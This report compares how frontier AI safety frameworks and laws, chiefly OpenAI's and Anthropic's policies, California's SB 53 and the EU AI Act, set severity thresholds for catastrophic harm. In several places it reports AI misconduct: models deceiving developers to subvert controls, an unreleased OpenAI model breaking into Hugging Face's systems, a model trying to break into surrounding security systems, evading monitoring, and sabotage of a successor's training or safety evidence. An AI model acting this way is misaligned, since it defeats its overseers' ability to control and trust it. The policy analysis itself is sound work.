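# How AI risk frameworks define "catastrophic" and "severe" harm

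## What a severity definition is and what it decides

In a frontier AI safety framework, the developer of a highly capable AI model sets out which large-scale harms it wants to prevent, how it tests its models for the ability to cause them, and what it will do if a model has that ability. Companies began publishing these frameworks in 2023, and several American states and the European Union have since written similar duties into law. Most of these texts depend on a phrase such as "catastrophic risk", "severe harm" or "systemic risk". A severity definition specifies how many deaths, how much damage or what other kind of loss a harm must involve for the phrase to apply. These definitions vary widely. OpenAI's voluntary policy starts at thousands of people killed or injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, California's law SB 53 starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously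 injured or more than $1 billion in property damage, and some texts contain no figure at all.

### Risk, floors and scales

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes the same definition from international standards. Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened, however unlikely it is. A meteor strike on a city would be very severe but is very improbable, while a wrist broken on an icy pavement is far less severe and far more likely. When a company calls a risk "low", it may mean that the harm is unlikely, that it would be small, or some combination of the two, and a reader needs a definition of severity to know which.

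A definition can express severity as a floor or a scale. A severity floor is the smallest harm that the definition counts. It doesn't distinguish between harms above that level. For example, if household insurance has an excess of £250, the insurer pays nothing towards a £200 window, but a £300 carpet and a house that has burned down are both above the floor. A severity scale is an ordered set of levels, each with its own figures or description, such as first-, second- and third-degree burns. Koessler and colleagues explain that the levels may be exact numbers, ranges (such as 10,000 to 100,000 deaths) or plain words like "severe".

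OpenAI's and California's figures are both minimums. A chemical weapon attack that kills 60 people and a pandemic that kills 60 million both exceed California's figure, which provides no way to rank one above the other.

### Four jobs

Most obviously, a severity definition determines which risks a framework covers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, identifies these risks by four features in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*: the harm is severe, the model makes the danger worse than existing tools such as search engines already do, there is a credible path to the harm, and the harm could arrive suddenly or be impossible to undo. Companies handle other risks through their ordinary risk management. The Forum acknowledges that developers have no standard figure for severity, but offers "tens of billions of dollars" as an indication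 of large-scale economic damage.

A severity definition can also justify a capability threshold, which is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards, such as the ability to talk a novice through making a known pathogen. Explaining why the threshold is set at that level, and not lower or higher, requires describing the harm that the ability could lead to. Koessler and colleagues point to a practical benefit of doing this in a common unit, such as expected deaths. A company that measures cyber risk and biological risk in the same unit can set both thresholds at the same level of danger, while one that sets each threshold by intuition may tolerate far more danger in one field than in the other without noticing.

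Reporting is separate because it concerns events that have already happened. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" includes the death of one person, serious harm to someone's health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. According to a summary of frontier AI laws by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice have ten days to report a death and two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure.

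The hardest task is deciding how much risk may remain once safeguards are in place, which requires a probability as well as a severity figure. Older industries specify both. In American aviation, Koessler and colleagues report, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Even for the same severity, acceptable frequencies differ widely across industries and countries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, they range from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion.

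AI frameworks rarely state the probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores company policies, gave OpenAI zero on having a fully quantitative risk tolerance. OpenAI's policy had a severity figure but did not tie it to a specific risk or a probability. The EU Code of Practice requires companies to define in advance what level of risk they accept but lets them choose that level, as explained by CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

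A figure that suits one of these jobs can be wrong for another, as SB 53 shows. Its floor of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion defines "catastrophic risk", which a developer's framework has to address. If California had used the same floor for reporting, a model could escape its developer's control and kill one person, or twenty, and the developer would not have to tell the state. The legislature avoided this with a second definition. In the text of the law, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a loss of control that causes any death or bodily injury is a "critical safety incident". The term also covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls, even if nobody is harmed, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Using a floor of one death for coverage would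 be as bad a mistake, because a developer would have to plan for every way in which a general-purpose system might contribute to a fatal accident, and the plan would lose its focus on mass harm.

### Why the tests measure something else

Developers can test whether a model is able to do certain things, but they cannot test directly whether it will cause thousands of deaths, so several steps separate the test result from the severity figure.

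Analysts start with an outcome, such as an epidemic that kills thousands. They then write a threat scenario, which describes who might cause the outcome and how. For example, a person with little training might obtain a known pathogen, grow it and release it. Next, they ask which of those steps the person could not manage without help, and which model abilities would provide that help. Those abilities become the capability threshold. One of Meta's examples, cited by the Frontier Model Forum, is "PhD level proficiency in biology". The last step is an evaluation, which may be a set of laboratory questions or a trial that compares novices with and without the model. The number of deaths appears only in the outcome, so if a company raised its minimum death toll from 50 to 5,000, the evaluation would stay the same unless someone also revised the steps in between.

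Developers have good reasons for working this way. As Koessler and colleagues note, there have been few past incidents from which to estimate the risk, and rare, extreme events are hard to estimate in any field. The risk also depends on facts outside the model, such as how many people want to carry out an attack and how well society has prepared for one. Governments hold much of that information, while the companies know what their models can do and how customers use them. Capability tests are also uncertain, but much less so. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes capability thresholds as the most common type in use, and as a compromise because they are easier to measure than risk and more closely related to it than the amount of computing power used in training, the other convenient measure.

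The drawback of capability thresholds is that a capability is only an indirect sign of risk. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly seemed to ask whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. A threshold set this way may be stricter than necessary, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have strengthened its defences. They advised companies to first decide how much risk is too much, model how capabilities could lead to harm, find the capability level at which the risk crosses the limit, and then rely mainly on capability tests. Because risk estimates were so unreliable, they wanted companies to use the risk limit to help set the capability threshold, but not to determine it alone.

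Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to carry out such a calculation. For each type of attack they write the expected yearly harm as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm done by one success. The harm attributable to AI is the value of this product with AI assistance minus its value without. Some invented numbers make the formula concrete. If there are 20 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, and a success kills 500 people and injures nobody else, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. If a new model raises the attempts to 30 and the chance of success to 2%, the toll becomes 300, so the model adds 200 expected deaths a year.

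A severity floor applies to h, the 500 deaths from one successful attack, which the model has not changed. That number is well above California's floor and below OpenAI's, but the expected harm is the same whichever floor is used. A capability test mostly helps estimate P. It helps little with N, which depends on how many people want to try and on how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues therefore multiply the harm by a further factor for the type of release. The factor is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's own servers, lower when only vetted users have access, and can be higher when anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

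A method exists for calculating a capability threshold from a severity figure, but its results are not yet very reliable. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues chose the success rates, attack volumes and release factors themselves, as illustrations, so the result rests on assumptions. Their evidence on what models can do comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which they do not treat as a direct estimate of success against real targets. For biological weapons, they judged the evidence too thin to support any number, and nobody can yet use the method to reach a defensible threshold.

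The companies also differ in where they put the severity term between a model's capabilities and the harm that could result. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, in the version that Anterola and colleagues examined, refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", so applying it requires a judgement about outcomes. OpenAI's threshold describes what the model can do, so a model could cross it without crossing Google DeepMind's.

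### Where the definitions come from

The early frameworks started from capabilities, which partly explains why the harm figures are so loosely attached. In September 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the idea of a "responsible scaling policy" in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Under such a policy, a developer would name the specific observations about dangerous capabilities that would make it unsafe to keep building larger models, test for them regularly, and pause if its protections fell behind. The proposal did not quantify the catastrophes it was meant to prevent. Anthropic published the first such policy the same month, crediting ARC Evals with the idea. It described catastrophic risks as those where a model "directly causes large scale devastation", and it sorted models into safety levels loosely based on the US government's rules for handling dangerous biological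 materials. OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework before the end of the year.

The practice spread in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, had agreed to publish safety frameworks. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, AGORA's copy), each company committed to set thresholds at which "severe risks" would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It also committed to explain how it chose the thresholds and to give examples of situations that would cross them. If no safeguard could keep a risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

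The commitments do not define "severe" or give a figure for it. A closing note allows companies to define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which a model is used, or other relevant factors. Companies were to choose their own thresholds, with advice from their home governments where appropriate. According to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries agreed at the same summit to develop shared thresholds. Two years later, Anterola and colleagues still found that the companies had set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification, and that the thresholds differed even in the categories of risk they addressed.

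Severity definitions now appear in voluntary company policies, statutes, compliance frameworks and the EU Code of Practice. Voluntary policies are the oldest, and a company can rewrite its own. Statutes are harder to change. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. According to METR's summary, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of the risks they target and take effect on 1 January 2027, although the Illinois requirement to publish a framework starts a year later. These laws have led to compliance frameworks, which companies publish to meet a legal duty and which may be separate from their voluntary policies. In California, a developer that breaks its own compliance framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The EU Code of Practice is voluntary, but it explains how a developer can comply with the AI Act, which binds anyone who places a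 sufficiently powerful model on the European market.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared nine laws, bills and other frameworks up to June 2026. It found that they largely agree on procedures, which require developers to write a safety framework, publish at least a version of it, and assess and reduce the risks. They disagree on what counts as a catastrophe. The American bills use casualty and dollar figures, while Europe takes a broader approach that includes disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental damage. A large American developer that sells in Europe has to work under both approaches, as well as any definition it has written for itself.

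## OpenAI: thousands of deaths in one document, 50 in another

OpenAI's voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines severe harm in terms of thousands of people. Its compliance framework, which it published in May 2026 to meet American and European rules, also uses the phrase "severe harm" but gives a figure of 50 people.

### From "many individuals" to "thousands of people"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) defined "catastrophic risk" in a footnote as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or the death of or severe harm to "many individuals". The term included existential risk, meaning threats to the survival of humanity. The definition gave a rough figure for economic damage but not for the number of people killed or harmed, so a reader could take "many" to mean 30 or 30,000.

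The beta also had four levels, from Low to Critical, for each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI said that "severity" increased with each level, but it defined the levels by what a model could do, not by how much harm could result. For example, a Medium model could help experts create a known biological or chemical threat, while a High model could help someone who had taken an introductory biology course do the same. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place. It called its thresholds speculative.

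The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced "catastrophic risk" with "severe harm" and changed the threshold from "many individuals" to "thousands of people" killed or gravely injured. The economic figure stayed the same. OpenAI explains in a footnote that its other safety work covers many harms below this level, and that a high bar gives the worst risks attention "commensurate with their magnitude". The high bar sensibly keeps a small set of strict rules focused, but it leaves a chemical attack that kills 300 people, for example, to the other safety work. The framework's promise to withhold a model until safeguards are ready applies only to risks of severe harm.

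Severity is also only one of five criteria for what OpenAI calls a tracked category, an area of capability that it tests regularly and sets thresholds for. Most of the others resemble the Frontier Model Forum's: a credible path to the harm, a danger that existing tools do not already create, and effects that are sudden or irreversible. OpenAI adds that the capability must be measurable. A capability can therefore threaten thousands of lives and still not be tracked. In 2025, for example, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its "research categories", which it studies further but does not give High and Critical thresholds.

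OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. In the beta, a model at the Critical level could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and OpenAI listed the dangers as control of nation-states, the extraction of secrets and interference with democracy. These harms are hard to measure in deaths or dollars. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's explanation that the framework covers risks meeting "a specific definition of severe harms" and that persuasion does not fit the criteria. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. Mowshowitz agreed that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. The decision shows that a definition can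 change what a framework covers, although persuasion may also have failed other criteria.

### The harms that version 2 describes

In version 2, OpenAI describes the harm that could follow from reaching each threshold. A model that reaches a High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches a Critical threshold also needs them during development.

| Category | Harm at High | Harm at Critical |
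|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Terrorist attacks with known types of agent become more likely and more frequent | A new agent could cause "millions of deaths" and significantly disrupt public life |
| Cybersecurity | Existing kinds of attack become automated and more numerous; an autonomous model might also get past OpenAI's own controls | One actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself |
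| AI self-improvement | AI research may begin to accelerate, so safety work must already be well advanced | New capabilities and risks could appear too quickly for people to oversee, and people could lose control of the AI system |

Only the description of a new biological agent includes a number, and OpenAI had already used that phrase in the beta. If "thousands" means 2,000, two million deaths would be a thousand times the framework's minimum. The other descriptions do not show how the harm would reach the human or economic figure. For self-improvement, the danger is indirect, in that OpenAI might fail to notice or control other risks in time.

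OpenAI rates a capability High if it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open a new kind of route with no ready precedent. The number of deaths doesn't separate these two levels either. A model's ability to help a novice make a known pathogen would be rated High whether the resulting outbreak killed 3,000 people or 3 million.

### The figure of 50

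OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's compliance framework for California's SB 53 and a public summary of the safety framework that the EU Code of Practice requires. It defines systemic risk to include "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", such as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident.

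| OpenAI document | People | Money | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, December 2023 | Death of or severe harm to "many individuals" | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Not specified |
| Version 2, April 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Not specified |
| Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | More than 50 fatalities | $1 billion in property damage or losses | Yes |

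"Thousands" must mean at least 2,000, and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, so the Preparedness Framework's threshold is at least 40 times the other document's in people and at least 200 times in dollars. If OpenAI meant 5,000 people, the threshold in people would be 100 times as high.

The two documents also balance lives against money differently. If the two figures in each definition are equally serious, one death or grave injury corresponds to $100 million of damage in version 2 ($200 billion divided by 2,000), while one death corresponds to $20 million in the compliance framework. OpenAI does not claim that the figures are equivalent.

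The ratios are only approximate because the documents count different things. Economic damage can include lost trade and wages, which may not count as property damage. Version 2 counts grave injuries, while the compliance framework's figure counts only deaths. If a nerve agent killed 40 people and gravely injured 2,500, the attack would be a severe harm under version 2 but would not reach the compliance framework's 50 deaths. Version 2 also has no single-incident rule, so it could count a hundred separate attacks that killed 30 people each, or 3,000 in total. No single one of those attacks would reach the compliance framework's figure.

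SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so "fatalities" is narrower than the law the document is meant to satisfy. The practical effect may be small, because OpenAI says elsewhere in the document that "systemic" risks cover everything California defines as catastrophic, and the word "including" makes the 50 deaths an example rather than a strict limit. But an employee who relied only on the sentence with the figures could overlook an attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 500.

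OpenAI uses the same definition for systemic risk under the EU AI Act, and that definition has no casualty figure. The European rules also explain why manipulation returns in the compliance framework, which lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four risk categories and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. Such campaigns could do great damage without killing anyone or destroying any property, so they can count as a systemic risk only because the definition is open-ended.

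### OpenAI's explanation for having two definitions

When it released the compliance framework, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The *Frontier Governance Framework* itself says that the Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk" because the older policy is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and to reflect OpenAI's changing practices, including those that go beyond the law.

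That is a fair reason for keeping two documents, since a company may want to revise its own policy without rewriting a legal one. But it doesn't explain why the threshold for harm in the company's own policy is so much higher. The Preparedness Framework is stricter in some ways. For instance, it requires safeguards while OpenAI is still developing a Critical model, whereas the compliance framework mainly covers released models, with some coverage of internal use. In most cases, however, the compliance framework sets a lower threshold for the size of the harm.

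### A lower floor with the same thresholds

A floor 40 times lower might lead to lower capability thresholds. Comparing the High and Critical levels of the Preparedness Framework with the three "risk tiers" in OpenAI's compliance framework would show whether it did.

For biological and chemical weapons, Tier 2 is almost word for word the same as High. In both, a model gives a person with basic technical training meaningful help to create a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Tier 3 repeats Critical. The model can either help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or, once someone connects it to the right equipment, complete the whole process of making a biological weapon without human intervention.

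The cyber tiers are nearly as close. Tier 3 has the same two tests as Critical. The first is whether a model can find and exploit flaws unknown to the software's makers, across many well-protected critical systems and without human help. The second is whether it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets from a general instruction. Tier 2 repeats the main abilities in High but adds that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations".

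The scheme adds a Tier 1, which version 2 lacks, for models that add little to public sources or give limited help. It also adds separate tiers for loss of control, based on how independently a model can work and how well it can evade monitoring. At Tier 2, for example, a model performs roughly like a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably avoid detection. Version 2 mostly treats such abilities as research categories and sets thresholds only for AI self-improvement. Neither addition lowers the existing thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI has not yet written any tiers for harmful manipulation, which it considers better suited to monitoring after release than to testing beforehand.

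For weapons and cyberattacks, the stated harm fell while the capability descriptions stayed almost the same. This could be reasonable for infectious diseases. A novice who can make a known pathogen might infect a dozen people or start an epidemic, depending on the pathogen, the place and the public health response, so a test of the model could hardly show whether 50 or 2,000 people would die.

The argument is weaker for chemical weapons, where the death toll depends more on how much of the substance an attacker can make and spread. The compliance framework puts a model that gives experts "minor uplift" in Tier 1, the lowest tier. Yet an expert who released a chemical agent in a crowded station could kill more than 50 people. If the model's help counted as a material contribution, the risk would meet the definition even though the model was only in Tier 1. Cyberattacks raise a similar problem,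 because an attack that destroys $1 billion of property may require much less skill than one that does $200 billion of economic damage.

OpenAI probably kept its existing thresholds and added the legal figure afterwards. The wording of the High and Critical tiers dates from April 2025, before California passed SB 53, and the company describes the new document as an application of its existing approach. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the tiers contain no probabilities and don't link any level of ability to 50 deaths or any other death toll.

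### The rewrite announced in August 2026

The Critical threshold first became relevant on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached Critical in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching the thresholds it had imagined, mostly in 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) also attributes the rewrite to a test in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

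OpenAI kept using the existing framework while it worked on the new one. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and restated both of version 2's tests. The evidence was about Astra's capabilities. The model scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. In expert-led tests, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI did not estimate how many people such attacks might kill or how much they might cost.

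The definition of severe harm mattered more to the next decision, whether to release the model. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards would "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, Sol tried to break into surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. These results are evidence that the safeguards improved, but they do not show how likely an attack causing $200 billion of damage remained, or what likelihood OpenAI would have accepted. A critique of version 2, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already called the standard for safeguards at the High level "super vague" and objected that the required level of assurance was unclear.

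OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The report on its safety tests, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), still relied on the Preparedness Framework, which required safeguards even for use inside the company. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to set out a structured, evidence-based argument for safety before continuing any major training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and feedback. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn these practices into formal rules.

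On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its controls during research, internal use and public release. According to a detailed account by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access, requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The account mentions no new number of deaths or amount of damage, and the document's section headings concern containment, monitoring and incident handling.

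These changes to OpenAI's safety practices are substantial, but they do not redefine severe harm. As of early December 2026, the company does not appear to have published a replacement for version 2, so the minimum threshold of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars still seems to apply.

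## Anthropic: a policy that declines to set a number

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first used figures close to the ones OpenAI uses today and later removed them. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy now sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount for "catastrophic risk". The company's separate documents for regulators and legislators rely on the definition in California's SB 53.

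### The figures of 2023

In the first version of the policy, from September 2023, Anthropic defined catastrophic risks as "large-scale devastation" that an AI model directly causes and that would not have occurred without it. Its examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In its announcement on the same day, Anthropic (2023) used nearly the same definition without the figures.

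Anthropic gave its figures as illustrations, whereas OpenAI's beta, which followed three months later, made the same sum of money part of its definition. In a footnote, Anthropic described the figures as the magnitude it had in mind and warned that the worst catastrophes could be much larger. The footnote also limited the policy to direct damage, as opposed to "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role". If AI put millions of people out of work and riots followed, the deaths would probably have fallen outside the policy. The policy did cover a biological weapon built with a model's help, because Anthropic listed deliberate misuse as a source of catastrophic risk.

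The 2023 safety levels depended partly on this definition. A model reached the third level if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, so an assessor could ask whether the misuse might kill thousands. A model could also reach that level by succeeding at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help, a test unrelated to death tolls.

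### From examples to "plain meaning"

By October 2024, when Anthropic rewrote the policy around capability thresholds, the introduction no longer included the figures. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company still promised not to train or deploy models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, but the introduction didn't indicate how large such a harm would be. The eleven notable changes described in the changelog include longer intervals between tests and new duties for staff, but not the removal of the figures.

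Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which applied from May 2025 until February 2026, has no glossary entry for catastrophic risk, though it explains terms such as "effective compute". The first weapons threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic compared what such people could do with the model and with the online resources of 2023, assuming that they had funding and up to a year. Anthropic admitted in a footnote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". Instead it kept a confidential list of the weapons capabilities that concerned it, which it planned to share with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. Choosing that list presumably required a judgement about which weapons could do enough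 damage, but the public could not see that judgement.

Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, still appears to be current in early December. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic reserves "catastrophic risk" for the "most severe" harms that advanced AI could cause. Its examples are threats to humanity's existence and upheaval that fundamentally destabilises global systems. It says it intends the term's "plain meaning", not any statutory definition.

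The plain meaning is broader than the examples suggest. Most people would call an earthquake that kills 3,000 people a catastrophe, although it threatens neither human existence nor the stability of global systems. An AI-assisted attack with the same death toll clearly counted in 2023. Under version 3.4, it counts in the ordinary sense of the word but may not count if Anthropic's examples are the guide. The words "most severe" suggest that the threshold has risen, but the footnote does not make clear whether it has.

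### Severity threat by threat

Version 3.4 still describes severity in its capability thresholds, but differently for each threat. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic refers to weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages", again without defining "catastrophic".

The policy is more specific about novel weapons, a threshold that Anthropic revised in May 2026. The threshold covers weapons that could cause events with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". Even two million deaths, a low figure for that pandemic, would be 40,000 times California's figure of 50. The benchmark is familiar, but COVID-19 also closed schools and cost trillions of dollars, and Anthropic does not specify which consequences a new weapon would have to match. An agent that killed 200,000 people and stopped much of world trade for a year could fall on either side of the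 threshold. The benchmark also suits biological weapons better than chemical ones, because chemical agents do not spread from person to person.

Anthropic imagines a team of attackers with, for example, millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace an expert whom the team would otherwise have to recruit from a few hundred world-leading specialists.

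The threshold for automated research uses more numbers than any other. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Anthropic fears that automated research could threaten international security and rapidly disrupt the global balance of power, but it puts no figure on either harm.

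### A harm without casualties

The remaining threshold concerns misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to act independently and deceive people. Such a system meets the threshold if its sabotage could plausibly make the odds of a later global catastrophe "irreversibly and substantially higher". For now, Anthropic is mainly concerned with AI systems inside AI companies. A model that helps build its successor could tamper with the successor's training, or with the evidence people use to judge whether the successor is safe.

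An inspector who falsifies a dam's safety records does a similar kind of harm. The dam may stand for decades, but a collapse has become more likely, and the engineers who could prevent it do not know. A colleague who discovers the forgery can have the dam inspected again. Anthropic likewise notes that irreversible sabotage would generally be sabotage that nobody has noticed.

A death toll is hard to apply to an act that only makes a catastrophe more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a global catastrophe over the next 30 years is 2%, and an act of sabotage raises it to 3%. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, the sabotage has added ten million expected deaths. But nobody has died yet, and there is a 97% chance that the catastrophe won't happen in those 30 years.

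This harm is a change in the likelihood of a later catastrophe, so defining its severity requires figures for the size of that catastrophe and the increase in its probability. Anthropic gives neither figure. "Substantially higher" could mean a rise from one in a million to two in a million, which doubles the risk but adds very little to it, or a rise from 20% to 25%, which is proportionally smaller but far worse.

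### The documents for regulators and legislators

| Document | Purpose | Meaning of "catastrophic risk" | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Guides Anthropic's own decisions and recommends safeguards to the industry | "Plain meaning", no figure | Chemical and biological weapons; misalignment; automated research |
| Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | Meets legal duties under SB 53 and other rules | For duties under SB 53, that law's definition | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation |
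| Advanced AI Framework, June 2026 | Proposes rules to governments, mainly the US federal government | Recommends a definition in line with SB 53 | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; automated research |

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said in its announcement that its voluntary policy would continue to reflect what it considers best practice, even where that differs from the law. OpenAI also separated its voluntary policy from its compliance framework five months later. California's minimum threshold therefore applies to Anthropic's duties under SB 53, however the company defines a catastrophe elsewhere. The December announcement did not mention harmful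 manipulation, but Anthropic listed it as part of the framework in July 2026, probably for the same European reasons that led OpenAI to include it in its own compliance framework.

The documents also cover different dangers. The voluntary policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks, although one that did $300 billion of damage would have matched the 2023 examples. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the February rewrite removed radiological and nuclear risks and all references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had previously been assessing. They found no explanation in the policy, but they guess that Anthropic now considers these risks unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

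In its June 2026 proposal, Anthropic (2026) describes a catastrophic risk as one in which a developer's model will "materially contribute to significant death, injury, or damage". A footnote recommends aligning the definition with SB 53. Under one enforcement option, a government agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Developers would want to know in advance which harms could lead to these penalties, and a judge would need a definition to apply. This may help explain why Anthropic recommends a number to legislators but does not set one in a policy it interprets itself.

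### Whether the policy needs a number

Anthropic does not say why it prefers the plain meaning, but it does explain why it no longer specifies future tests and safeguards in detail. It believes AI is developing too quickly to know in advance which evaluations will show that a model is dangerous or which safeguards will be enough. A figure for severity could go out of date in the same way. A precise definition can also take a lot of work. Anthropic revised its automated research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

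The best reason to leave out a number is that some of the worst harms cannot be counted. Sabotage that makes a later disaster more likely has no death toll, and neither does a sudden shift in the balance of power between states. A company that sets a strict numerical minimum for harm may stop tracking such dangers because they do not fit the definition. OpenAI gave a similar reason for removing persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. An open definition at least avoids that mistake.

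A number can also make an assessment look more exact than it is, since capability tests reveal very little about death tolls. It may also encourage the wrong kind of argument. Williams and Freund describe a perverse incentive in the old policy, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. If the floor were "thousands of deaths", a company with that incentive might argue that an attack would kill only 900 people, whereas under the plain meaning of "catastrophic" it would have to argue that 900 deaths were not a catastrophe.

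A framework can also compare well with others without setting a number. In December 2025, when version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was in force, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the company 34%, the highest score of 12 companies, against a median of 18%. But 34% is still a low score, so it is weak evidence that the approach is good enough.

Outsiders have a strong reason to want a figure, because Anthropic now regularly publishes conclusions about how much risk its models pose. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, states that "Expected harm from known misalignment is low". For some other forms of misalignment, it describes catastrophic harm as "likely" or "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. What these words mean depends partly on the size of the harm, and the policy sets no minimum. For example, a model might create a one in ten million chance per year of a global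 pandemic and a one in 50 chance of a chemical attack that kills 200 people. If only the pandemic counts as a catastrophe, the company can truthfully report that catastrophic risk is very low, but the same statement would be false under California's definition.

Without a written minimum for harm, the meaning of "catastrophic risk" can also change while the wording stays the same. The policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, responsible for "judgment calls on policy interpretation", and the officer and the chief executive decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. One of the policy's strongest remaining promises is that, if Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Whether that argument has to cover an attack that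 kills 500 people depends on how the company interprets the term.

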